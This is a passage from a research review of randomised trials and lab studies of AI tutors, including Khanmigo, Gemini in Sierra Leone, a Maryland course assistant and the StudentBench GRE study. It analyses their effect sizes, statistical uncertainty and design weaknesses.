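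Little of this improvement remained a week later. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of pupils with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of pupils without it (p = 0.065). The two groups scored about the same on the matching unpractised question, which supports the view that the tutor taught something specific. Without the rule, pupils with the tutor did slightly worse on practised material. Averaged over both halves of the trial, the tutor's effect on practised questions was almost exactly zero.

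Oreopoulos and colleagues had predicted that the tutor and the rule would work best together, and one of their estimates supports this at the usual 5% level. But they measured several outcomes, and for each outcome with no real effect, a p-value of 0.065 or lower occurs by chance about one time in 15. They reasonably focus on the first exercise, because nearly everyone reached it, while fewer pupils under the rule reached the second. The test had only four questions and followed a single lesson, so it would take a longer trial to tell a small benefit from none.

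The result, if real, is modest, but so was the effect of practice. Among pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule, a class period of practice raised the share of correct answers a week later by only about 5 points per question. An extra 3 points from a tutor would be useful if the gain recurred lesson after lesson.

### Studying something new

In those experiments, learners practised problems on mostly familiar material. Several of the clearest positive results involve students who used AI to study a new topic or prepare for an exam.

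Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. In half of the lab sessions, students could use AI and were given ordinary ChatGPT, with no tutoring instructions. In the others, they could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All the students then took a test alone, and 205 of them returned about a week later for another test and essay, both unannounced.

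| | Without AI | Effect of allowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | +7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| Self-assessed knowledge straight afterwards (0–10) | 4.8 | −0.1 |

The students who could use AI had learned more but did not feel that they knew more, whereas the Turkish pupils with the hint tutor felt they had gained but had not. In both experiments, a survey of how much learners think they know would have been misleading about the AI's effect on learning.

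A week later, the effect is about half as large in points but three quarters as large in standard deviations (SDs). The later test had ten questions instead of five, so scores varied less by chance and each point is a larger fraction of an SD. The drop could be due to chance, and so could all of the remaining effect (p = 0.068).

Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the later session, so its smaller result may be more trustworthy.

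Essays written with AI can be a misleading guide to what students can do alone. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and identified 9% of users, probably six or seven students, who had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, they scored 0.14 SD below. Students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations scored only 0.09 SD higher on the first essay but 0.24 SD higher on the later test. Because the students chose how to use ChatGPT, these figures don't show what caused the difference, and estimates from so few students are imprecise.

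Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to three groups to prepare for an exam with money at stake. One group had only the textbook material, one could use an AI tutor throughout, and one had to read alone before using the tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and the exam was in economics, according to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, and students with free access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. If the two AI groups were of equal size, the effect was about 0.33 SD with free access and 0.13 SD with the restriction.

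That result fits poorly with the idea that an AI tutor teaches more when students have to struggle first. Perhaps the students got more from the text when they could ask about a sentence as soon as it confused them. However, this was a laboratory session with a prize for doing well, which gave students a reason to use the tutor to learn, while homework often gives them a reason just to finish.

The most striking positive result comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard, where Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built an AI tutor and compared it with active lessons in class. Among the 194 students, those with the tutor learned more than twice as much in less time, as Liang reports in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*. They also felt more engaged and motivated. Kestin and Miller had also worked on the study in which physics students learned more from active lessons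 but felt they had learned less.

Good active teaching is much harder to beat than a textbook. Miller described the existing course as "very, very well taught" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). But the students with the tutor worked alone at home, as the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* points out, while the others had to keep up with a class. Some of the benefit could come from studying at one's own pace, which good videos and exercises might also allow. The researchers recommend the tutor for introducing difficult material, so that class time can go to harder problems, but their result does not show that it could replace the class.

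### What separates the good results from the bad

The effects are easier to compare in SDs. (For NUMI and Eedi, the conversion treats each answer as simply right or wrong.)

| Experiment | Compared with | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Same problems, with books | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions | Same problems, alone | −0.19 SD |
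| Bastani and colleagues, hint tutor | Same problems, with books | −0.01 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, with mastery rule, a week later | Same platform, with worked solutions | +0.06 SD |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Human tutors | +0.11 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Web and library sources | +0.21 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook material | +0.23 SD |

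The two negative results come from assistants that gave answers on request during practice, so the obvious explanation is that learning suffers when the AI does the learner's work. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI and randomly steer some people towards using it differently. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, it made no detectable difference. One of those compared a tutor designed to guide students with ordinary ChatGPT. The other gave students written advice, which led them to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

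In the Turkish trial, one of the four, the hint tutor beat the plain chatbot by 0.18 SD on the exam, but this only brought its pupils level with those who had no AI. Steering a chatbot away from giving answers can therefore prevent harm without producing any gain over ordinary practice.

Even in that trial, the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. The hint tutor had correct solutions, while the plain chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the experiments on fractions, GPT-5 had the correct solution to every problem and people still did worse afterwards, so accuracy alone evidently doesn't protect learners. This makes it more likely that the hint tutor did better because it withheld answers. But the comparison is between Turkish teenagers and American adults, and a trial of an accurate chatbot that gives answers freely to the same pupils would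 settle the question.

The kind of task may matter as much as the kind of help. Students practising a skill learn it by solving problems, so an AI that solves the problems for them takes away their chance to learn. A student reading about carbon capture for the first time lacks information, and an AI can explain the topic and still leave the student to think about it. This would explain why ordinary ChatGPT helped students at Middlebury while a similar chatbot harmed pupils in Turkey, and why free access was best in the economics experiment.

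There are exceptions. In Pardos and Bhandari's *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised mathematics problems. Those given hints written by ChatGPT gained 17%, against 1.85% for those with no help, although the hints were not reliably better than ones written by human tutors. LearnLM also helped pupils while they were practising. In both cases, people could not ask a chatbot for the answer and copy it. The hints experiment also made a weaker comparison than the one in Turkey, because people without hints had no help, while the Turkish pupils without AI had their books.

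The studies also differ in the learners' age and pay, the subject, the AI model and the test. A multiple-choice test on gene editing mostly checks whether a student remembers and understands an explanation, which ChatGPT is good at giving. The Turkish exam checked whether pupils could carry out a solution, which they needed to practise. So the kind of test, rather than the kind of task, could explain the pattern of results. None of these experiments split one set of learners into a group that used an AI for reading and a group that used the same AI for practice, then gave both the same exam. Until one does, it is a plausible guess that the difference between study and practice explains the results.

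The size of the average benefit is no more certain. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and got 0.19 SD, with a range from 0.08 to 0.29. That average combines results for tutors and ordinary chatbots, some compared with textbooks and others with good teaching. A school that wants to add a tutor that gives hints to an ordinary practice lesson would learn more from the Turkish trial, where the effect was about zero, or the Tennessee trial, where the benefit was at most small.

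## Trials of tutors in schools and universities over weeks and months

The Hamilton County school district in Tennessee, where pupils spent one class period on NUMI, also hosted a two-year trial of Khanmigo. The trial's researchers believe it is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools so far.

### Two years of Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools where pupils who are behind in mathematics attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to ask questions and give hints but not answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

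The outcome was MAP, a standard mathematics test that the district gives every pupil three times a year. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance.

Khan prefers to quote 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. Pupils leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis, since dropping them would have removed some of the program's successes. As a result, the Khanmigo group spent only about 61% of its second-year terms in the sessions, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14. This assumes that pupils get no benefit from the program after they leave. If they keep some, 0.14 is too high.

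The trial compares two whole programs, so it can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compare their result with an earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which estimated that an hour of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo raises MAP scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Their own estimate, with Khanmigo, was 0.0072 SD. They conclude that practice without the AI tutor could explain the scores. That is right, but the 0.0072 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.008 either way, so a tutor that doubled the value of an hour's practice would also fit the data.

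They also found that pupils who mastered more skills per week gained more on MAP, while the number of chats made no difference once they allowed for skills mastered. I put little weight on the second result. If Khanmigo helps, it presumably does so by helping pupils master skills, and holding mastery fixed hides that benefit.

### A tutor that pupils seldom ask

The message logs from the second year are better evidence that Khanmigo contributed little. Although 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, the median pupil sent one on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

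A tutor that coaches well can easily end up unused. If Tom gets an exercise wrong and asks Khanmigo for help, it replies with a question, so asking means more work now in return for a benefit he may not notice until a test. Guessing again is quicker. Pupils who are lost may also not know what to ask. (Some of the silence is harmless, since a pupil who spots a slip doesn't need a tutor.)

Suppose that talking to the tutor after a mistake makes a pupil 10 percentage points more likely to solve a similar exercise later, and that pupils talk to it after 17% of their mistakes. The average gain over all mistakes is then 1.7 points. Improving the conversations until each adds 15 points would raise the average to 2.6. Getting pupils to talk to the tutor after half of their mistakes would raise it to 5, if the extra conversations also added 10 points each.

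In 47,000 of the 56,362 logged Khanmigo exercise sessions with a mistake, the pupil sent the tutor nothing. Ratings of Khanmigo's messages would not reveal this problem, because these sessions contain no conversation to rate. Studies like MRBench avoid the problem by supplying the pupil's side of the dialogue. A developer who relies only on ratings might make it worse by having the tutor withhold more help, which pleases raters but gives pupils less reason to ask.

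In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, easier to reach by opening the chat window by default, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change. A larger redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice came after the trial.

Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In a Stanford study of two school districts, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. One of the researchers said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor works. Oreopoulos and Low note that human tutors who encouraged the children raised their use of the program but not their achievement.

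### The same chatbot, a different order of exercises

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei during a five-month Python course for students from ten high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through each module's exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each exercise.

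The program keeps many guesses about a student's starting level, learning speed and highest reachable level. After each exercise, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit what the student did, including how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the conversation with the chatbot was. It then simulates many possible sequences of exercises, picks the one with the best predicted result, and sets only the first exercise in it.

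Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Those with the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher (range roughly 0.02 to 0.28).

Both groups had the chatbot, so this result measures the effect of the order of exercises, not whether the chatbot taught anyone. The difference would still have been 0.15 SD if the chatbot had helped or harmed every student by the same amount. Few trials of AI tutors isolate a single change in this way, because the tutored group usually gets several new things at once. The result also shows that a developer can improve learning from an AI tutor without changing how the tutor talks.

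Chung and colleagues present the result as evidence that conversations with a chatbot provide valuable information for choosing exercises. The trial didn't test this, because no group had a program that chose exercises using only right and wrong answers, and such a program might also have beaten a fixed order. Their evidence on this point comes from simulations.

A judge model scored the personalised group's conversations higher for productive use, such as asking for explanations rather than answers. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so the difference must have come from the exercises or the students. Someone comparing the transcripts without knowing this might have concluded that one group had a better tutor.

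It is less clear why the personalised order worked. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but the personalised group spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly the whole effect. They acknowledge that they did not randomise engagement, so something else could have raised both engagement and exam scores. The personalised group also got harder exercises on average. Chung and colleagues use a pilot to argue that difficulty alone can't explain the gain, but it had only 28 students, far too few to settle the matter.

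Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students with some experience of Python gained almost nothing. A fixed order may suit beginners badly, but the p-values for the two groups suggest that this gap could also be chance. The main result is also weaker because it covers only 770 of the 1,047 participants. The team excluded students who dropped out or whom it suspected of cheating, among others, though it found no significant difference in attrition between the groups.

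### A university assistant that lowered grades

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025 it randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 students. Where students with and without access to the tutor took the same course, those with access finished with grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, including those where the comparison was only with a similar course, their grades were an estimated 0.29 SD lower, but this result was less certain (p < 0.10). The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated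 AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities, by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison.

However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and around 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the people who used it, the average loss per user would have to be 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would take an average student into the bottom 3% of the class, in many cases after one conversation. Bartanen concludes that the result is not believable as an effect of using the assistant, and I agree.

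The assistant could still have had an effect without being used much. Students might have seen it on the course website, concluded that AI was welcome, and used ordinary ChatGPT instead. Instructors might also have taught differently once the assistant was there. Both are guesses, and neither would be an effect of tutoring.

The assistant barely acted as a tutor, since it answered directly by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. Liu, Sweet and colleagues warn that their findings concern the assistant as the instructors set it up, and do not establish what a more guided tutor would do.

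Final grades are also a poor measure of what students can do alone. They usually combine exams with homework, which students can do with AI whether or not the university provides it. They may also include credit for participation. The participation that fell so sharply covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, so a student who skipped some could lose marks without knowing any less.

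Instructors also grade differently. Suppose their average grades vary with an SD of 0.4, measured in student SDs. With 15 instructors in each group, the difference between the group averages would vary by chance with an SD of 0.4 × √(2/15), or about 0.15. A gap of at least 0.29 in either direction would then appear about one time in twenty, even without an assistant. The same-course comparison avoids comparing different subjects, but it includes fewer instructors, so chance differences between them affect it more. A common exam, marked by people who didn't know which section each student attended, would have removed most of this doubt.

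### Tools that instructors designed

A month later, a second large university trial reported nearly the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors of applied science and mathematics courses to design their own AI tools and helped build them. They randomly assigned 55 classes to start using the tools at once or to wait a term. About 7,200 students took part over three semesters.

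The trial compares changes in exam results between classes with AI and classes still waiting for it. If scores rose from 70 points in earlier terms to 74 in a class with AI, and from 70 to 71 in a waiting class, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The main analysis used only supervised exams taken in person, most of them on paper. The tools raised individual students' scores on these exams by 0.32 SD (range 0.06 to 0.59). An analysis of class averages gave 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51).

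I would use the lower figure, which comes from class averages that included all the students. The individual scores covered everyone in the waiting classes, but only those students in the AI classes who agreed to share them. If stronger students were more willing to share, the individual scores would make the tools look better than they were.

Li and colleagues left out ten sets of exam results because students might have used AI in the exam. They had not registered this rule in advance, which leaves some room for doubt, but it is hard to object to because scores from those exams would have measured assisted performance. They also dropped two classes that never properly introduced their tools, which is a mild version of dropping pupils who don't open the tutor. Analyses that kept these classes gave similar results.

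A more serious problem is that the tools' designers taught the courses, so they probably also wrote the exams, as teachers do at most universities. The gains may well be real learning, but on a narrower range of problems than a reader would assume from the figure.

The tools also did many things besides tutoring. Eighteen classes had tutors for practice and feedback and 19 had coaching tools that asked questions, but 25 had tools for finding course materials, and eight had role-play with simulated clients or organisations. The average class combined three functions. The trial had too few classes to show which functions worked.

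In surveys, 16 times as many students said the AI tools improved their experience as said the tools worsened it. But ordinary course evaluations did not improve (the estimate was −0.11 SD, with a range that includes zero), and neither did measures of engagement such as attendance and homework completion.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Maryland to whether instructors who knew their students or a central team designed the tools. That could be true, but one trial measured supervised exams and the other final grades, and instructors who volunteer to build a tool for their own course probably also make more effort to get students to use it. To test the explanation, a trial would have to give some of these instructors a standard tutor and the same amount of help as the rest.

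### Gemini in pairs

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial behind the 0.258 SD gain from Guided Learning, in which pupils used the tutor as part of their lessons. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use it in two of their four weekly periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, sharing a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers wrote the first prompts for pupils to type.

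In these classes, 69% of pupils got at least the planned 12 hours. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini, and pupils took them on paper, according to the trial's registered *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)*. Half of the questions covered the topics from those weeks and half covered broader mathematics. These are among the better tests in any trial of an AI tutor, but the effect is still uncertain, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

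The report also gives an effect of 0.38 SD for completing 12 hours, which is harder to defend. That figure is roughly 0.258 divided by 0.69, a calculation that assumes pupils who fell short of 12 hours, even those who did 11, learned nothing extra. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to only 0.19 SD over 12 hours, half as much.

Besides using Gemini, pupils in the Gemini classes got tablets or computers, worked in pairs, and had lessons with a set structure that teachers had to prepare in advance. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but the comparison classes carried on with standard lessons. Google and Fab AI stress that the result reflects all of these changes together. A third group that did the same paired lessons with printed exercises would have shown how much Gemini itself added.

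Stronger pupils gained more. By the report's estimate, a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. A pupil who reads English slowly or has never used a tablet may get less from a text chat. But the personalised exercises in Taipei seemed to favour beginners, so these trials don't show a general rule about whom AI tutors help.

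In the Sierra Leone trial, scaffolding questions made up 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions 2.1%. Ghahramani (2026), announcing the result for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, took such figures as a sign that the approach was working. But the hint tutor in Turkey also kept to hints, and its pupils did no better on the exam than those with books. Pupils in Sierra Leone shared devices, so the researchers could not link conversations to individual scores or check whether pupils who got more questions learned more. Another Gemini model also classified the messages, and it may share the tutor's biases.

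### Ten years of platform records

Most students use AI outside any trial, usually as an ordinary chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this use in the records of ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on an interactive graph. If students were using AI to finish their work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen, while the time they spent on graph problems should not.

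Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. On a related placement test, college students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. It is hard to think of an explanation other than AI.

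The evidence on knowledge is weaker. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For students who had got 60% right before, that would mean a drop to 53% (odds of 1.5 falling to 1.125). The uncertainty range is 46% to just under 60%, so the true loss could be large or almost nothing.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use during study caused the loss. Their strongest evidence is that the same calculation gives a large rise on unsupervised tests, which they think no other explanation would predict. But students who use AI during unsupervised tests would produce that rise whatever had happened to their knowledge. For example, if students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, their scores on supervised tests would fall more for word problems than for graphs, while using a chatbot would hide the decline on unsupervised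 tests. Data linking each student's AI use to that student's later answers would help to decide between the two explanations, but the records don't include it.

This kind of study can show what millions of people do when no researcher has asked them to change anything. It can also rule out explanations that would affect both kinds of problem equally, but not another change that affected only word problems. It concerns chatbots that students use to get answers, and provides little evidence about tutors that refuse to give them.

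Comparing people who chose to use a tutor with people who didn't gives even weaker evidence. Among 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona with access to an AI tutor called Goblins, those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. Barshay points out that the frequent users might have been keener on mathematics.

### Comparing the trials

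The headline effects of the five randomised trials range from −0.37 to +0.32 SD, but the trials differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Trial | What came with the tutor | Who used it | Test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Practice software matched to each pupil's level | Nearly all tried it, few used it often | District's standard test | +0.06 a year |
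| Python course, Taipei | Personalised exercises (both groups had the chatbot) | Available to both groups | Course exam on paper, outside graders | +0.15 |
| University assistant, Maryland | Guidance for instructors and students | About 15%, many of them once | Final grades | −0.29 (all courses) |
| Instructor-designed tools, 19 universities | Simulations, role-play, help in finding materials | Uneven | Supervised course exams | +0.26 (class averages) |
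| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Devices, pair work, structured lessons | 69% for at least 12 hours | Outside company's test on paper | +0.26 |

The gains in the last column come from different tests, so they are a poor basis for ranking the tutors. The smallest gain was on a broad standard test, on which tutoring programs had small effects long before language models. One of the largest was on exams that the tools' designers probably wrote. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add state exam results to the Khanmigo trial, which may make it a stricter test of the tutor. Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each pupil's exercises, but not state exam scores.

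The comparison groups differed too. Pupils without Khanmigo got remedial lessons in small groups, often with other software. In Sierra Leone, the comparison group had ordinary lessons in a country with few qualified teachers, which probably left more room for improvement. The margins of error are also wide enough that most of the positive results could reflect the same true effect of around 0.1 SD.

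Use depended heavily on who had to start the conversation. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini because their teacher had planned the lesson around it, while pupils in Tennessee had to decide after each mistake whether to ask the tutor. This is probably the most useful practical difference between the trials, but the hint tutor in Turkey showed that more use doesn't guarantee more learning.

None of these trials tested learners months after the tutoring had ended. The Tennessee researchers did look for the first year's gain in the next autumn's scores and found no sign of it, but the gain was so small that they could hardly have detected it.

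None of these trials removed only the conversation while keeping the exercises and lessons the same, either. Eedi's second trial, described in *Launched*, comes closer. It has four groups among 1,525 pupils in ten British schools. When a pupil gets a question wrong, one group sees fixed explanations and practice, another talks to a human tutor, and the other two talk to an AI tutor. In one AI group, the tutor is given only the question and the likely misconception. In the other, it is also given the pupil's history. The conversation opens automatically. As in Eedi's first trial, human tutors check every AI message before the pupil sees it.

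The trial's outcome measure is STAR Maths, a standardised test. According to the trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), a plan with 1,200 pupils had a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between the two AI groups, but only a 59% chance of detecting 0.1 SD. A trial of that size could easily miss a benefit as large as Khanmigo's. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

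Another Eedi trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap*, runs from September 2026 to June 2027 with the same kind of test. Its AI tutor also starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and pupils can call in a human tutor. Their teachers get emails with teaching tips, so this trial too will measure the combined effect of the package.

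## Studies that rate the conversation and test the same learners

A few studies rate tutoring conversations and also test the learners who took part, so they can show whether people learn more from the tutors and conversations that get better ratings. The school trials tested learners but gave little evidence about which conversations had helped them, and benchmarks such as MRBench rate messages without testing learners.

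### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

The largest of these studies is *StudentBench*, which the company Handshake AI ran in the summer of 2026 with 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each person took a 27-question test in quantitative or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Immediately afterward, they took a second test with new questions.

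Former GRE question writers and experienced tutors wrote the tests in two forms, matching each question on one form with a question of the same format, subtopic and difficulty on the other. The quantitative and verbal parts of the study each had 13 AI tutors, 12 of which were in both parts. The AI tutors planned the lesson, chatted by text and set practice problems. Their instructions were short and let them choose what to teach.

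| Hour spent with | Sessions | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors (the 12 used in both parts) | 153 to 179 each | 12.1 to 16.0 |
| Human tutors | 140 | 14.9 |
| Unrelated videos | 190 | 7.8 |

Taken together, the AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 points more than the videos did (range 4.08 to 8.21), or about one and a half to two extra right answers. They came 0.58 points behind the human tutors (90% interval −2.18 to +1.03). That interval lies entirely within the study's equivalence margin of 0.25 SD (4.09 points).

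That margin is generous, because an AI tutor could lose more than half of the human tutors' 7.04-point advantage over the videos and still fall within it. The interval is more reassuring, since even at its lower end the AI tutor would lose only about a third of that advantage.

The result is weaker in the verbal part, where the AI tutors were 2.19 points behind the human tutors (−4.31 to −0.07) and narrowly failed the equivalence test. Each part also had only nine human tutors, and 102 of the 140 human sessions belong to a single cluster linked by shared tutors or students. A simpler analysis that ignored pre-test scores did not establish equivalence in either part.

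A bigger gap in the design is the lack of a group that spent the hour doing GRE problems without a tutor. People with an AI tutor answered about 21 practice problems each, while those watching videos answered none. The 6.15 points therefore include any effect of practice alone, which in the Turkish trial was as large as the effect of practice with the hint tutor. The study also can't show whether any of the gain lasted until the next day. Handshake AI funded the work and recruited the participants through its own platform, but it has published the data and code, so others can check the analysis.

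### Three rankings of teaching and one of learning

*StudentBench* also ranked the AI tutors' teaching in three ways. Fifty-one GRE experts compared pairs of lesson plans for the same student without knowing which tutor had written them. Their comparisons produced one ranking of the plans and another of the practice problems in them. For the third ranking, a program searched each conversation for six signs of good tutoring, such as a request for an explanation or an early invitation to try a problem.

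Experts preferred some tutors' plans and problems to others', and for most pairs of tutors the difference exceeded the margin of error. Anthropic's Opus models did well in all three rankings. But a test across the 12 shared tutors found no detectable difference in how much their students learned (p = 0.755), and some tutors with low teaching scores matched the human tutors.

The study doesn't report how any of its three teaching rankings correlates with learning, but its published figures are enough to calculate the correlation for the conversation ranking. The score below is the percentage of sessions in which a sign appeared, averaged over the six signs.

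| Tutor | Conversation score | Rank of 12 | Learning gain | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89 | 1 | 12.6 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87 | 2 | 16.0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82 | 4 | 12.2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71 | 7 | 15.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66 | 11 | 14.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66 | 12 | 12.1 | 12 |
| Human tutors | 61 | – | 14.9 | – |

Across all 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation is −0.01, but 12 noisy averages aren't enough to show that the conversation makes no difference.

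Each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the 12 averages have an SD of 1.33. Most of the spread is therefore noise, and the true differences between tutors have an SD of about √(1.33² − 1.20²) = 0.57 points. As in the studies of student ratings, noise shrinks any true correlation. Here it shrinks to 0.57/1.33 of its size, so a true correlation of 0.5 between conversation score and learning would show up as about 0.2. With 12 tutors, chance alone produces rank correlations between about −0.6 and +0.6. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200 tutors.

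The same figures suggest that which of these tutors a learner uses matters less than whether they use one instead of watching videos. If the true SD across tutors is 0.57 points, the best of the 12 would beat the average one by about 0.9 points, while an hour with the average tutor beats an hour of videos by about 6 points.

The conversation score is also crude. Two of the six signs appeared in nearly every AI session, so they can't distinguish the AI tutors from one another. Another sign is a worked solution of at least 140 words after a student's reply, whereas Perczel and colleagues treated long messages as a fault. The 140-word minimum also partly explains why the human tutors came last, since they were speaking and rarely talked for that long at a stretch. *StudentBench* acknowledges that it did not check whether the six signs predict learning. A better rubric might predict learning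 even if this one doesn't.

Students could press a button to dispute an answer, and they disputed fewer quantitative answers from the tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71, or 0.90 for the experts' ratings of accuracy alone). Students disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's quantitative problems, the highest rate of any tutor. GPT-5.4 mini's students still gained 13.0 points on average over both parts, not detectably less than students of the other tutors.

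### From fast replies to higher scores

*StudentBench* suggests that speed may help explain why tutors with low teaching scores did so well. In the quantitative sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more practice problems right gained more on the final test. All three links are statistically significant, but the first two are small.

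| Change | Associated difference |
|---|---|
| Replies 10 seconds faster | 5.2 more student messages |
| 10 more student messages | 0.52 more practice problems right at the first attempt |
| 10 more practice problems right | 5.6 more points of gain |

Even if each link were causal, replies that came 10 seconds faster would add 0.15 points to the gain (0.52 × 0.52 × 5.6/10). One test question is worth 3.7 points, so this is about a twenty-fifth of a question.

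The links may not be causal either. The third is by far the strongest and the least surprising, because students who get many practice problems right are often better at the material already. Adjusting for one earlier test removes only part of that difference. The first link may arise because students who are badly stuck ask harder questions, which take a model longer to answer. The link between messages and correct practice was no longer significant (p = 0.091) when the researchers compared messages in the first half hour with practice in the second.

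In the verbal sessions, all three links are in the same direction, but none is significant after correction for 276 comparisons. Students in these sessions sent fewer but longer messages, so the number of messages may be a poor measure of their involvement.

The pattern also disappears when tutors are compared instead of sessions. Faster tutors got more messages (a rank correlation of −0.81 between reply time and messages), but reply time had almost no correlation with learning gain (−0.01). GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply and got the fewest messages of the 12 tutors, yet its students had the second-highest average gain. These averages are as noisy as before, so they don't rule out a benefit from speed, but they give developers little reason to expect one.

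### Twenty minutes of conversation or five of reading

A study can also compare conversation with no conversation. Schmucker, Xia and colleagues (2024) built *Ruffle&Riley*, a tutor in which the learner explains a lesson to Ruffle, a simulated student, and can ask Riley, a simulated professor, for help. GPT-4 plays both. The researchers tried it on adults recruited online, using a 640-word text about the parts of a cell.

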